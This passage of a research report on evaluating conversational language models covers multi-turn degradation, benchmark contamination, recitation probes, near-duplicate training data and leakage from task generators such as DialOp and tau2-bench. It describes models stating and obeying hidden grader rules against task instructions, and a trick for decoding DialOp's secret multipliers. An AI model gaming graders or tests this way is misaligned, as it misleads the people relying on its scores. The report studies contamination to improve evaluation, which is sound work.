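Later results suggest that the damage depends heavily on the task. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, let the user reveal details, change them, or switch to a different task. Each conversation ended with the original task, so they could check the final answer automatically. GPT-5.5 had these scores, with each kind of change happening twice:

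| Task | Everything at once | Details revealed gradually | Task switched | All three kinds of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 99.0% | 96.0% | 87.5% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80.0% | 76.0% | 65.0% | 71.0% |
| Searching documents | 65.0% | 46.0% | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Fixing software | 86.0% | 80.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |

Revealing the details gradually barely changed maths scores but lowered search scores by 19 points. The software test had only 50 problems, so each one is worth two points and the small differences in that row mean little. Some of these losses probably occur because models act on things the user has mentioned but no longer wants, a problem described in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026).

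Most of the user's messages in Tack and colleagues' test came from a script and didn't depend on the model's replies. They still made sense, because someone can say "Wait, I forgot to mention" after almost anything. This is a useful middle ground between a recorded dialogue and a live partner, because the model must continue from its own earlier replies but can't get more information by asking a better question.

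Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, studied models that search for documents before answering. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average across ten models, but Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points. With some search methods, turning the question into short clues caused the entire loss, and spreading the clues over several messages recovered part of it because the system could search again. Training may also reduce the weakness. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models using their own answers to full requests, and describes the gap as largely closeable.

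All of these tests used live or scripted conversations about stored problems. They support testing how a model handles its own earlier replies, but they don't show that the problems must be newly generated.

Some evidence suggests that live conversation also changes how models compare. In *ChatBench* (2025), GPT-4o led Llama-3.1-8B by 25 percentage points when each model answered benchmark questions alone, but by only 5 in one of the conditions where people used the models to answer. People can contribute their own knowledge, which probably helps the weaker model more. *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (2025) compared 20 fixed tests with people's preferences after talking to the models, and none of the tests ranked the models exactly as people did. An exact match is a strict standard, though, and some tests came much closer than others.

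### What fixed datasets do well

Recorded dialogues contain things that would be hard to generate. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions, including their follow-ups. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the second follow-up. The follow-ups may just have been harder, which can't be ruled out because there was no single-message version to compare them with. *ToolTurns* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own results, because its automatic judge wasn't given the evidence a model had gathered for earlier requests.

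Fixed datasets are cheap to reuse because the model writes one reply per turn and nobody has to pay for a partner. The simulated conversations of Laban and colleagues cost about $5,000, and human partners would have cost far more. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), which tested translation systems on both scripted and live conversations, treats the choice between them as mainly one of cost. Seeing the earlier conversation helped the systems only a little, so a live partner added less to the test.

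A recorded test is also easy to repeat. Sato, Kishinami and colleagues (2022), in *Bipartite-play Dialogue Collection for Practical Automatic Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, point out that researchers usually can't reproduce a test with human partners, because they can't get the same people under the same conditions. With a dataset, every model gets the same messages, and anyone can read an item to see why a model failed or whether the label is wrong. Researchers found and corrected errors in MultiWOZ this way. But published items may end up in a model's training data.

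Repetition makes controlled experiments possible too. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays finished conversations with the same user messages but changes the model's earlier replies. Because the user can't react to the changes, any difference in the result must come from the replies themselves. The experiment depends on fixed user messages, even though they make a recording a poor test of conversation. Recorded conversations can also provide a realistic start for a live one, if models take over partway through.

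Even an imperfect record may be good enough to rank models. *TurnWise* (2026) had a weaker model write the earlier replies in its test conversations, which changed the models' scores but usually not their order. A developer who wants to know how often a model will fail with customers probably still needs a live conversation.

For some conversations, nobody knows how to write a reward function. A program can calculate the value of an itinerary from a tourist's preferences, but there is no such formula for comforting someone or explaining a diagnosis to a frightened patient. Testers can still collect real examples of these conversations and ask experts to judge a model's replies. This method doesn't show how the conversation would have continued after each reply, but an environment with the wrong reward could precisely measure the wrong thing.

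## How do test items get into training data, and how much do they raise scores?

Published tests can end up in the text that language models learn from. This is called contamination, and it includes close variants of the test items as well as exact copies.

### Routes into the training data

The simplest way for test items to get into training data is for the test itself to be copied. Many tests are in public code repositories, and the programs that gather web pages for training collect them. People also quote test questions in blog posts, lessons and worked solutions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) lists both routes and two more that depend on the developers. Developers may fine-tune a model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples, using a set that contains test-like questions. Or they may add test items on purpose to get a better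 score. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds discussion forums, datasets built from other datasets, and distillation, in which one model learns from another model's output. Through distillation, a model could learn questions that its own developers had removed from their web data.

Test items can get into training data by accident, even when developers are careful. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the model Olmo 3. They found that one of the fine-tuning sets contained, word for word, at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had been reporting ZebraLogic scores, and has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find it only because the team publishes all of the model's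 training data.

With most commercial models, researchers have to look for indirect signs that test items were in the training data. Reddy and Karmakar searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. For 13.8% of them, the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. A model could have read those questions in training, though this doesn't show that any did. The researchers then reworded 100 other questions to describe people and things indirectly instead of naming them, and the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. However, the indirect questions may be harder. GPT-4o also did almost 9 points better on plain paraphrases than on the originals, which memorisation can't explain.

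### Test items in an agent's own instructions

An agent is a language model combined with a program that lets it take actions, such as changing a database record. τ-bench tests agents in live conversation with a simulated customer. Its airline section has 50 stored tasks, such as changing a flight, and a program checks the database at the end of each one. Researchers at Princeton run this test as part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares agents on several benchmarks.

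One of the agents tested in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) came with τ-bench's own code. It loaded a file of worked examples into the model's instructions, a technique called few-shot prompting. The paper reports that this file contained real test items. Strictly speaking, this wasn't contamination, because the model could read the items during the test without having trained on them.

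The team had already spent about $1,000 testing this agent. They found the leak by using a language model to look through the logs, and believe they would have missed it if they had looked only at the scores. The leaderboard's page, *TAU-bench Airline*, dates the agent's removal to 8 December 2025.

How much the leak helped is unclear. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) compares the removed agent with one that HAL kept, on the 41 tasks that involve the database. The removed agent scored higher with five of the nine models and lower with the other four. With GPT-4.1, it scored 51% and the kept agent scored 29%, but with DeepSeek-V3, it scored 22% and the kept agent scored 38%. The agents also differ in design, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of the leaked items.

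Live tests can also leak through their own logs. τ-bench's grader carries out the correct actions itself, then checks whether the agent left the database in the same state. Liu found that the software had copied the grader's actions into 68% of HAL's 2,334 public records of agents' airline tasks. In 58 records, the agent had done nothing, but the record contained a complete solution. HAL encrypts these files, which should keep web crawlers out, but it also publishes the means to decrypt them. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on the logs without removing the grader's actions will be training it on the answers.

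An agent with internet access may find test answers during the test, even if they weren't in its training data. In AssistantBench, a test of web research, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent had come across the official answer online, either in a copy of the dataset or in a research paper.

### Leaked items and targeted training

Developers can also raise a model's score by training it for a test without using the test's items, for example by writing similar questions, practising the answer format or guessing what the grader rewards. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this *benchmaxxing* in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, and use *benchleaking* for cases where the test items themselves enter the training data.

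If a model reproduces a test item that isn't in its instructions, it has probably seen the item before. A model that does well on a benchmark but badly on slightly altered versions of the same tasks may have a narrower skill than the score suggests, whether or not it saw those tasks in training.

MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo released in October 2026, looks for the second kind of evidence by comparing models' scores on 89 programming tasks from DeepSWE with their scores on slightly altered versions. The alterations include requiring lowercase filenames, and the tests are updated to match. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's 113 tasks were written from scratch to limit contamination. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

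They interpret this as a sign of overfitting to the benchmark, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. A model never trained for anything like DeepSWE might lose points too, and without such a model for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from familiarity.

Studies of school mathematics had the same difficulty in 2024. GSM1k is a set of new questions written to match GSM8K, a popular public set. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite the finding that accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new questions for model families such as Mistral. GSM-Symbolic turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and changed the names and numbers. Most models did worse, but critics objected that many of the drops were small enough to be chance. A model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 4 points on 100 questions, so a drop of a few points is weak evidence by itself. Some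 of the new numbers were also larger, which makes the arithmetic harder.

Evidence that a model has seen a particular test can be more direct. Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks to complete on a computer and grades them with hidden tests. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions don't mention vocal ranges, but when Qin and colleagues asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges that the hidden test checks.

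A music textbook could have supplied those ranges, so a single match might be a good guess. The researchers therefore used an automatic judge to count matches across many tasks. While solving tasks normally, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated a hidden rule in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3. When asked to list its instructions, it did so in 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for Kimi-K3. Part of this increase may reflect a more capable model being better at guessing what a grader wants. The strongest evidence comes from an earlier report by Schaeffer and Räuker, who edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules and found that the newer model still followed the hidden rule.

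### Getting a model to recite the test

Qin and colleagues also tested four base models, which are models not yet trained to follow instructions. A base model continues whatever text it receives. If it gets five solved questions and a sixth without an answer, it will write the answer and then often invent a seventh question in the same style.

The researchers used this tendency as a probe. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and removed the settings that normally stop the model after one answer. They then compared everything the model wrote next with the test items that were not in the prompt.

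An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, all the answer options or accompanying text, and the correct answer together. Differences in capitalization and spacing didn't matter, but a paraphrase didn't count. For programming tasks, the model had to reproduce the test's own solution, so a different working program didn't count.

After solving one HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, with their solutions. It even copied the misspelling "examble" from the original. These were the results for all four models on some of the 20 benchmarks:

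| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) reproduced | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) reproduced | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) reproduced | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) reproduced | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score on all 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
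| Average with no credit for leaked items | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

The last row shows the researchers' Anti-Hack score, calculated by marking every leaked item wrong and leaving the total number of items unchanged. ERNIE drops from first place to last on this score.

This is strong evidence that ERNIE trained on test items, but the 16.6-point fall doesn't measure how much they raised its score, because the Anti-Hack score also excludes credit for questions the model could have answered anyway. ERNIE's Anti-Hack score on HumanEval, 3.66%, is the share of problems that the model didn't recite.

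A better estimate comes from comparing ERNIE's accuracy on the items it recited with its accuracy on the others. The published percentages are precise enough to work this out:

| Benchmark | Items ERNIE recited | Accuracy on recited items | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 427 of 500 | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | about 1,057 of 1,319 | 92% | 86–87% |
| GPQA | 155 of 448 | 76% | 50% |

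On OpenBookQA, the leak seems to have made almost no difference, because the questions are easy for a model like ERNIE. On GPQA, ERNIE scored 59% overall but only 50% on the questions it didn't recite, which is about what the other three models scored on the whole test, so the leak may have raised its score by about nine points. These estimates are rough because ERNIE may have trained on items it didn't recite, which would hide some of the effect, and the recited items may have been easier or harder than the rest.

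ERNIE also scored highest on HellaSwag, PIQA and MATH-500, where none of the four models recited any items. It may have fallen to last place as much because the penalty was severe as because it lacked ability.

The probe can produce both false positives and false negatives. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can easily write the other. The probe flagged between 12.6% and 14.4% of the dataset as leaked for all four models. The researchers say these matches aren't evidence of leakage but still subtract them, which accounts for about a third of the small losses of DeepSeek and Hy3. False negatives can occur with HumanEval+, which has the same questions as HumanEval but different reference solutions. ERNIE recited 98.8% of its questions, but only 6.1% with the required solution. A model may also have trained on an item without being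 able to recite it, so a result of zero doesn't prove that the training data was clean.

### Near-duplicates

Developers usually try to remove test items from their training data by searching for matching text. GPT-3's developers looked for matching runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's looked for matching strings of 50 characters. This method finds copies but misses reworded versions of the same problem.

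Spiesberger and colleagues call such problems semantic duplicates. For example, MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that turns a list containing other lists into one flat list. Olmo 3's training data contains a function that does the same job by another method, with different variable names. A model that learns from that function can solve the MBPP exercise, but a text search finds little overlap between the two.

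To find out how common these duplicates are, the researchers took all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a random 1% of its earlier training data, about 260 gigabytes altogether. They converted each piece of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picked out the pieces closest to each test item. A language model then judged whether each piece and the test item it was paired with were the same problem. The researchers checked 190 of the pairs by hand and found that the model missed some duplicates but rarely labeled different problems as duplicates.

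Researchers found at least one duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 75.9% of problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Together, several published filters removed only 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

These figures don't necessarily mean anything improper happened. Flattening a list is a common task, and any large collection of Python code will include it. If the training data covers the whole test, the score no longer measures how well the model handles new problems, even though a developer could reasonably argue that a model should learn common tasks.

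To measure the effect on scores, the researchers split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of the items in one half, and tested it on both halves. One benchmark was MuSR, whose puzzles require several steps of reasoning about a story.

| Fine-tuned on | MuSR, half used | MuSR, other half | MBPP, half used | MBPP, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 66.0% | – | 46.4% |
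| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| Similar texts that weren't duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6% | – | 48.8% |

On MuSR, accuracy surprisingly rose by about 20 points even on stories the model hadn't seen in any form. The model can't have memorised those answers, so it must have learned something about how MuSR puzzles work. The training examples included reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which probably helped.

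Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain like this shallow generalisation if it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones. Their evidence that it doesn't extend to related benchmarks is weaker. Accuracy on a different set of detective stories stayed at about 28%, but random guessing would score 24%, so that test may have been too hard to show any improvement. The MBPP duplicates raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like a more general improvement in programming. Most of the ZebraLogic duplicates barely helped, and one kind lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

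Real training sets contain far fewer duplicates than these. The researchers estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate a given test item. They imitated this by adding four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR puzzles to a set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the other 125 puzzles than after training on clean data.

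That is a large effect, but the rate comes from simple Python exercises, and the Olmo 3 data that was searched contained no natural duplicates of MuSR. Duplicating 125 puzzles at once also meant that MuSR puzzles made up 5% of the training set. Olmo 3 showed no difference on the unseen puzzles after five passes, and part of the later gap appeared because the model trained on clean data got worse. The experiment shows that a modest number of near-duplicates can raise a score by 10 points, but not that they have done so for any published model.

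A model can score higher on a test item after training on duplicates of other items in the same benchmark, which blurs the line between a leak and targeted training. New items of the same kind wouldn't remove that advantage, which matters for tests that draw all their problems from one generator.

### How much of this applies to dialogue?

These measurements come almost entirely from question answering, mathematics and programming. None of the 20 benchmarks that Qin and colleagues probed is a dialogue dataset, and neither are the four that Spiesberger and colleagues searched for. The measurements therefore don't show how much of MultiWOZ any current model has seen, or how much that would raise its score.

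MultiWOZ's conversations have been public since 2018 and could enter training data by the same routes. A model that had memorised the clerk's replies could get a perfect BLEU score by repeating them. Even without memorising the test conversations, a model could benefit from having seen the training conversations, which are about the same restaurants and hotels in Cambridge.

A researcher could easily try the continuation probe on MultiWOZ by showing a base model a few of the conversations and checking whether it writes out another. The strict matching rule would need some changes because a conversation is much longer than an exam question, and one wrong word in twenty messages would hide a leak. The corrected labels in version 2.1 would cause the same problem as the different solutions in HumanEval+, since a model might have learned the old labels.

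Leaked items may help less in a live test. Even if a model has memorized which flight the customer wants in a τ-bench task, it still has to hold the conversation and make the right changes to the booking. The few-shot agent had test items in its instructions, but with most models it still failed about half of the tasks or more.

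## Which kinds of leakage does a fresh draw stop?

A fresh draw changes the numbers in a problem, so an answer that a model memorised for an old problem is usually wrong for the new one. The instructions, the names and the generator itself stay the same. How much a leak still helps after a new draw depends on what the model has seen:

| What leaks | Example | Does a new draw remove the advantage? |
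|---|---|---|
| A played conversation | A DialOp transcript that ends with a good matching | Yes for the matching, no for the tactics |
| An instance and its answer | A customer's problem and the steps that fix it | Yes, unless the draw repeats the instance |
| A seed | The number 42, together with the public code | Yes, if nobody can guess the new seed |
| Prompt text and fixed names | The rules of Taboo, or DialOp's 39 places | No |
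| The generator's code | The range from which it draws each score | No |
| A good general strategy | Asking about the budget before suggesting a restaurant | No, and it shouldn't |

### Conversations, instances and seeds

All 409 human conversations from *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human–AI Collaboration* are public. The players earned about 90% of the possible reward in Assignment and Planning and almost 100% in Mediation, so the last proposal in a transcript is usually a very good answer. If a tester reused an Assignment instance from this set, a model that had memorised the transcript could copy the matching and score about 0.9. On a new table of scores, the same matching would do no better than a random one, which earns roughly 0.5 or a little more.

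The rest of a leaked transcript can still help a model after a fresh draw. In some of the Assignment conversations, both players listed everything they could see before making a decision. A model could learn that habit from the transcript and use it on any instance.

A published seed can leak a test problem when someone runs the public code with that seed and trains a model on the output. Seeing "seed 42" in training text teaches a model nothing about the problem that the seed produces. A new seed prevents the leak only if it is hard to guess. Programmers tend to pick small or familiar numbers, so a developer who made practice problems from seeds 0 to 9,999 could cover many testers' choices by accident. The number of possible seeds also limits the number of instances. A program that accepts any 32-bit number as a seed can produce at most about 4.3 billion instances with the same settings,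 however many combinations its parameters allow.

### How likely is a repeat?

Suppose a generator can produce *N* instances, all equally likely, and *m* of them have leaked. Then:

chance that a new instance is a leaked one = *m* / *N*

If *m* of *N* possible instances have leaked, a test of *k* newly drawn instances will contain *k* × *m* / *N* leaked ones on average. For example, if 100 of 1,000 possible instances have leaked, a test of 50 will include about five. If a model scores 40 points higher on instances it has seen, those five will raise its average score by about 4 points.

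In DialOp's Assignment task, *N* would be about 10¹²⁸ (101⁶⁴ possible tables) even if the generator rounded each of the 64 scores to a whole number from 0 to 100. A trillion leaked tables would therefore make no practical difference.

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, make the same argument for 44 types of reasoning problem, from sorting lists to Sudoku. They estimate that each type has more than 10¹⁵ possible instances and that any practical training set has fewer than 10¹² items, so the chance that a new instance repeats a training item is below 1 in 1,000. This bound is cautious because it holds even if the training set contains only problems of one type.

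The guarantee is weaker for some of the paper's tasks, such as N-Queens, which asks for a way to place queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The paper elsewhere gives a figure of only "more than 10¹²" for this task, and with *m* and *N* both at 10¹² the formula no longer gives any guarantee. The boards range from 4×4 to 12×12, so if no queens were already in place, there would be only nine different problems. The large totals also count combinations of settings and seeds, and two seeds can produce the same problem.

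*BeyondBench* uses software to check the answers to freshly drawn questions, since nobody has time to check them by hand. For puzzles such as Sudoku, a solver either confirms that there is exactly one solution or lists them all, and the test accepts any solution on the list. Without such a check, a generator could replace leaked questions with faulty ones.

### Near-duplicates

Generators with continuous parameters, which can take any value in a range, almost never produce the same instance twice, but they may produce one so similar to an earlier instance that the old answer still works.

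If Planning varied only the tourist's dislike of travelling, between 1 and 10 points per mile, two draws would hardly ever have exactly the same value. Yet a model that had memorised the best itinerary for each whole number from 1 to 10 would have a good answer for almost any new tourist.

The real tasks vary far more than this. In Assignment, the chance that all 64 scores fall within 10 points of those in a particular leaked table is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴. A model is therefore very unlikely to be tested on even a close copy of a leaked table, unless someone makes one on purpose.

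Instances that look different can also share the same logic. *BeyondBench* makes new Sudoku puzzles partly by swapping digits, for example by turning every 1 into a 7 and every 7 into a 1. There are 362,880 ways to relabel the nine digits, and none changes the puzzle's logic. A model that had memorized the old solution would still have to match the new puzzle to the old one, but a count of distinct instances overstates how varied the puzzles are.

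Looser similarities are much more common. Every tourist in Planning has a budget and dislikes travelling, so three decent places close together will often make a good plan. A model can learn this from old instances without remembering any of them. Spiesberger and colleagues saw such a gain on MuSR, where training on half of the puzzles also raised accuracy on the other half. Accuracy on a fresh draw from the same generator can rise in the same way.

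### Names, prompts and code

DialOp's 39 place names are the same in every Planning instance, but knowing them helps a model very little because the places' features and locations change. The locations always come from the same 39 points on the map, so a model could learn which points are close together, but not which places will occupy them in a new instance.

Knowing the prompt can help a model more, particularly if the environment enforces a strict format. In *clembench*, a describer who forgets to start with "CLUE:" loses the game at once. A model that has trained on the same instructions will avoid that mistake on every new word, so its score will rise even if its clues are no better. DialOp instead returns an error message and lets the model try again.

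The generator's code can reveal more than either. In Assignment, the secret multipliers are meant to stop the organisers from reading numbers to each other. But anyone who has read the code knows that the true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. An organiser sees about 26 of them, and the largest of 26 such numbers is 96 on average. If the largest number in the table is 480, the multiplier must be close to 5. The organiser can then divide every number in the table by 5 and quote scores that a partner with the same knowledge can use directly.

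This trick works on every new draw without a leaked instance. It could work especially well in self-play, because both players are the same model, so if one has learned the trick, so has the other.

Some descriptions of generated tests therefore overstate how well they prevent leakage. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* presents a program that generates chains of software functions, in which each function needs the result of another, and describes the test as contamination-free. This is fair for the individual problems, but a developer could still run the program, train a model on thousands of such chains and raise its score on new ones.

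Whether that would be a fault depends on what the model has learned. Srivastava and colleagues say that their protection covers only exact copies, and that they want to measure whether a model can learn a general method from similar problems. This is reasonable for sorting a list, because knowing how to sort means having a method that works on all lists. A method for working out DialOp's secret multiplier also works on all instances, but it wouldn't help anyone assign reviewers at a real conference.

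### A generator with 2,285 tasks

Some generators can produce so few instances that all of them can leak. One example is the telecom part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A simulated customer with a faulty phone can change its settings, but needs help from the agent, who works for a phone company, to find out which ones.

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, build each task from small parts called atomic subtasks. A subtask contains three kinds of instruction for the program:

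| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | Creates the fault | Turn on airplane mode |
| Solution | Repairs it | Switch airplane mode off again |
| Assertion | Checks the result | The phone must be connected to the network |

Subtasks that exclude each other, or are alternatives, go into the same group. To make a complete task, the program picks at most one subtask from each group and combines their instructions. It then tests the result by creating all the faults and applying all the repairs. The phone must pass every check after the last repair, and must not pass them all any earlier.

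A group with two subtasks offers three choices, since a task can include either subtask or neither. A group with one subtask offers two choices, so combining the first group with two of these gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, one of which has no fault. The telecom generator has 15 groups and covers three complaints: no service, no mobile data, and picture messages that won't send. Its groups combine to give 2,285 tasks.

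Barres and his co-authors drew 114 of these tasks for the standard test, each with two to nine subtasks. They balanced the sample across complaints and numbers of subtasks, because tasks with more faults are harder.

If only those 114 tasks had leaked, a new random sample of 114 would contain about six of them. But according to *Banking Data And Task Explorer*, a website that explains the benchmark's code, the public repository includes all 2,285 tasks along with the steps that solve them. So *m* equals *N* in the formula, and every task in a new sample is already public.

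Training on the whole set would also be cheap. One conversation with GPT-4.1 in both roles cost about 14.5 cents on average, so a developer could run every telecom task once for roughly $330.

Holding back some combinations of faults wouldn't hide the individual faults. The repository has just 20 tasks with a single fault, and a model that can fix those can already do most of what the longer tasks require. It could also learn which faults it should not try to fix. For instance, if the customer's SIM card is locked with a PIN, the right answer is always to transfer the call to a human. The phone company's records also cover only four customers and nine phone lines.

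Scores on the telecom tasks have risen quickly. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of them in the original paper. GPT-5 solved 94% in a run by Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-to-run tests, and 96% on the benchmark's own leaderboard. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* page now lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning the best models score too high for it to separate them. The rise may be due to better models, and these scores give no evidence of a leak. But a fresh draw can't test for one, because there are no unpublished telecom tasks to draw.

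### When testers stop drawing

A large generator offers no protection against leakage if the tester draws a set of problems once and reuses it. If that set leaks, every test conversation will use a leaked problem.

Many generated tests work this way. The 114 telecom tasks date from 2025, and *MAD-OPD* (2026) notes that more than 75 corrections to τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks did not change the telecom tasks. *Divergent Paths* (2026) selected 200 tasks from the official sets, including 76 from telecom, and ran three models 50 times each on every task, producing 30,000 conversations.

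The 817 instances of *clembench* 2.0 are also public, as are more than three gigabytes of transcripts of models playing *clembench* games. A transcript of a successful Taboo game contains the target word and at least one clue that worked. Schlangen and colleagues prepare a different set of instances for each numbered version of the benchmark, so a leak from one version should help models less with the next.

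DialOp's experiments also used a fixed sample, since the models in self-play got the same instances that people had already played. This did no harm at the time because nobody had released those conversations before the experiment. The same comparison today would use problems that have been public, along with good answers, since 2023.

A new conversation can also hide the fact that a model was trained on the same task. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) used τ-bench's 50 airline tasks to produce training conversations, then tested the trained model on the same 50 tasks in new conversations. The paper describes the result as performance on seen tasks. For τ²-bench, it used the official split into training and test tasks, with 40 telecom tasks in the test set. It warns that related uses of the agent's tools may still occur in both sets. In telecom they almost certainly do, since all of the tasks combine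 the same small set of faults.

### What a new draw costs

Producing new numbers for DialOp takes almost no effort, but replacing the human results is harder. Conversations typically took people about eight minutes, so repeating all 409 would take more than 100 hours of players' time. Players could also earn a bonus of up to $2. One of DialOp's tests gives models the first half or three quarters of a human conversation and has them finish it. If the tester changed the scores or preferences, this test would need new human conversations, because the human part of the old ones would no longer make sense.

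In *clembench*, the work needed for a fresh draw depends on the game. New Wordle words come from a longer stored list, and a program can generate new pictures for a drawing game, but someone has to help prepare new Taboo words when the list runs out. The models also have to play again. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about six hours on two graphics processors, so updating ten such models would take about 60 hours. Results for commercial models that are no longer available can't be updated.

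Tasks that need a realistic story cost more to write. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) added new tasks to all three parts of τ²-bench. Its program first learned which tool an agent tends to use after the previous two, then used these patterns to generate new sequences of actions. Language models wrote a customer's request to fit each sequence, made the tasks harder and checked that an agent could solve them. This cost about $2.50 per task, or $725 for the whole set, which is about as much as 18 runs of one model through the original τ²-bench at about $40 each.

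These prices are low for a company but may be high for a student. The new tasks can also leak into training data as soon as someone publishes them.

### Checking for a leak with public and private seeds

A seeded generator also lets researchers look for leaks directly. PARAMETR-Bench (2026), which tests scientific data analysis and involves no dialogue, has begun such an experiment. In one task, a model must use simulated measurements of galaxies to work out how fast an imaginary universe is expanding. The generator draws the expansion rate at random around a value that differs from the real universe's, so a model can't rely on the textbook figure.

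The experiment uses two sets of seeds with the same generator and difficulty settings. The public set is online with all its data and answers, in the hope that future models will train on it. The private set stays unpublished. Neither set should be harder than the other except by chance, so a model that has seen neither should do about equally well on both. If a later model does clearly better on the public set, it has probably seen those instances.

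There is no result yet. Four models completed both sets in May 2026, before the public data could have reached their training sets, and the plan is to test newer models after about a year. If the public set happened to be a little easier, the early scores will show by how much, and the tester can subtract that difference from the gap between the newer models' scores on the two sets.

The experiment may be too small to detect anything but a large effect. Each set has four seeds for each of four tasks, or 16 instances. A run involves about 1,900 yes-or-no checks, but these aren't independent, because one mistake early in an analysis can make everything after it wrong. If scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across instances, the difference between the two sets' mean scores would have a standard error of about 9 points. More seeds would reduce that error but cost more to run.

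Finding no gap between public and private scores would also be hard to interpret. The new models might never have trained on the public files, or they might have trained on them and gained nothing. They might also have learned from the generator's public code, which would raise their scores on both sets equally. The private instances aren't perfectly secret, since testing a commercial model means sending them to the company that runs it.

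The same check would suit DialOp well. A tester could compare a model's rewards on the released instances with its rewards on new ones from the same generator, without human players. For τ²-bench's telecom tasks, someone would first have to devise new types of phone fault.

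## Can a model overfit to the generator itself?

Developers can train a model on the same unlimited supply of problems that testers draw from. If a model has trained on thousands of Assignment problems from DialOp and a tester generates another, the scores in the table will be new to the model, but the table's size, the rules and the wording will be familiar. A high reward shows that the model can handle new problems from this generator, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would do on any other problem.

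Two comparisons help to separate these kinds of success:

instance gap = score on the training instances − score on new instances of the same task

task gap = gain on new instances of the trained tasks − gain on untrained tasks

The second formula uses gains, meaning the score after training minus the score before, because some tasks are harder than others. A large instance gap suggests that the model has memorised particular problems. If the instance gap is small but the task gap is large, the model has overfitted to the generator, so it improves on anything the generator produces but not on other tasks.

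### Ten thousand levels of a video game

The instance gap has a history in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward. Researchers often tested these programs on the same Atari games they had trained on, which made it hard to tell a skilled player from one that had memorized a series of moves.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) wrote Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, for *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on levels outside those sets. With small training sets, the agents overfitted strongly in almost every game, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

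In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues presented the training levels in a fixed order, and a player had to finish each level to reach the next. In most games the players became competent at the early levels, though they rarely got past the 20th. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the players had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

These players were small neural networks trained from scratch, so a language model may need far fewer examples. A generator like DialOp's could easily produce even 10,000, so a developer could probably close the instance gap. Procgen doesn't measure the task gap, because it tested each player on the game that player had trained on.

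### Playpen

*Playpen* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) turns *clembench* into a training environment for language models. It trains models on seven of the 15 games: Taboo, three versions of Wordle, two games about describing pictures made of text, and one about keeping track of what the other speaker knows. It then tests them on new instances of those seven games and on the other eight, which include Codenames, a text adventure and finding the way around a map.

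They compared three ways of training:

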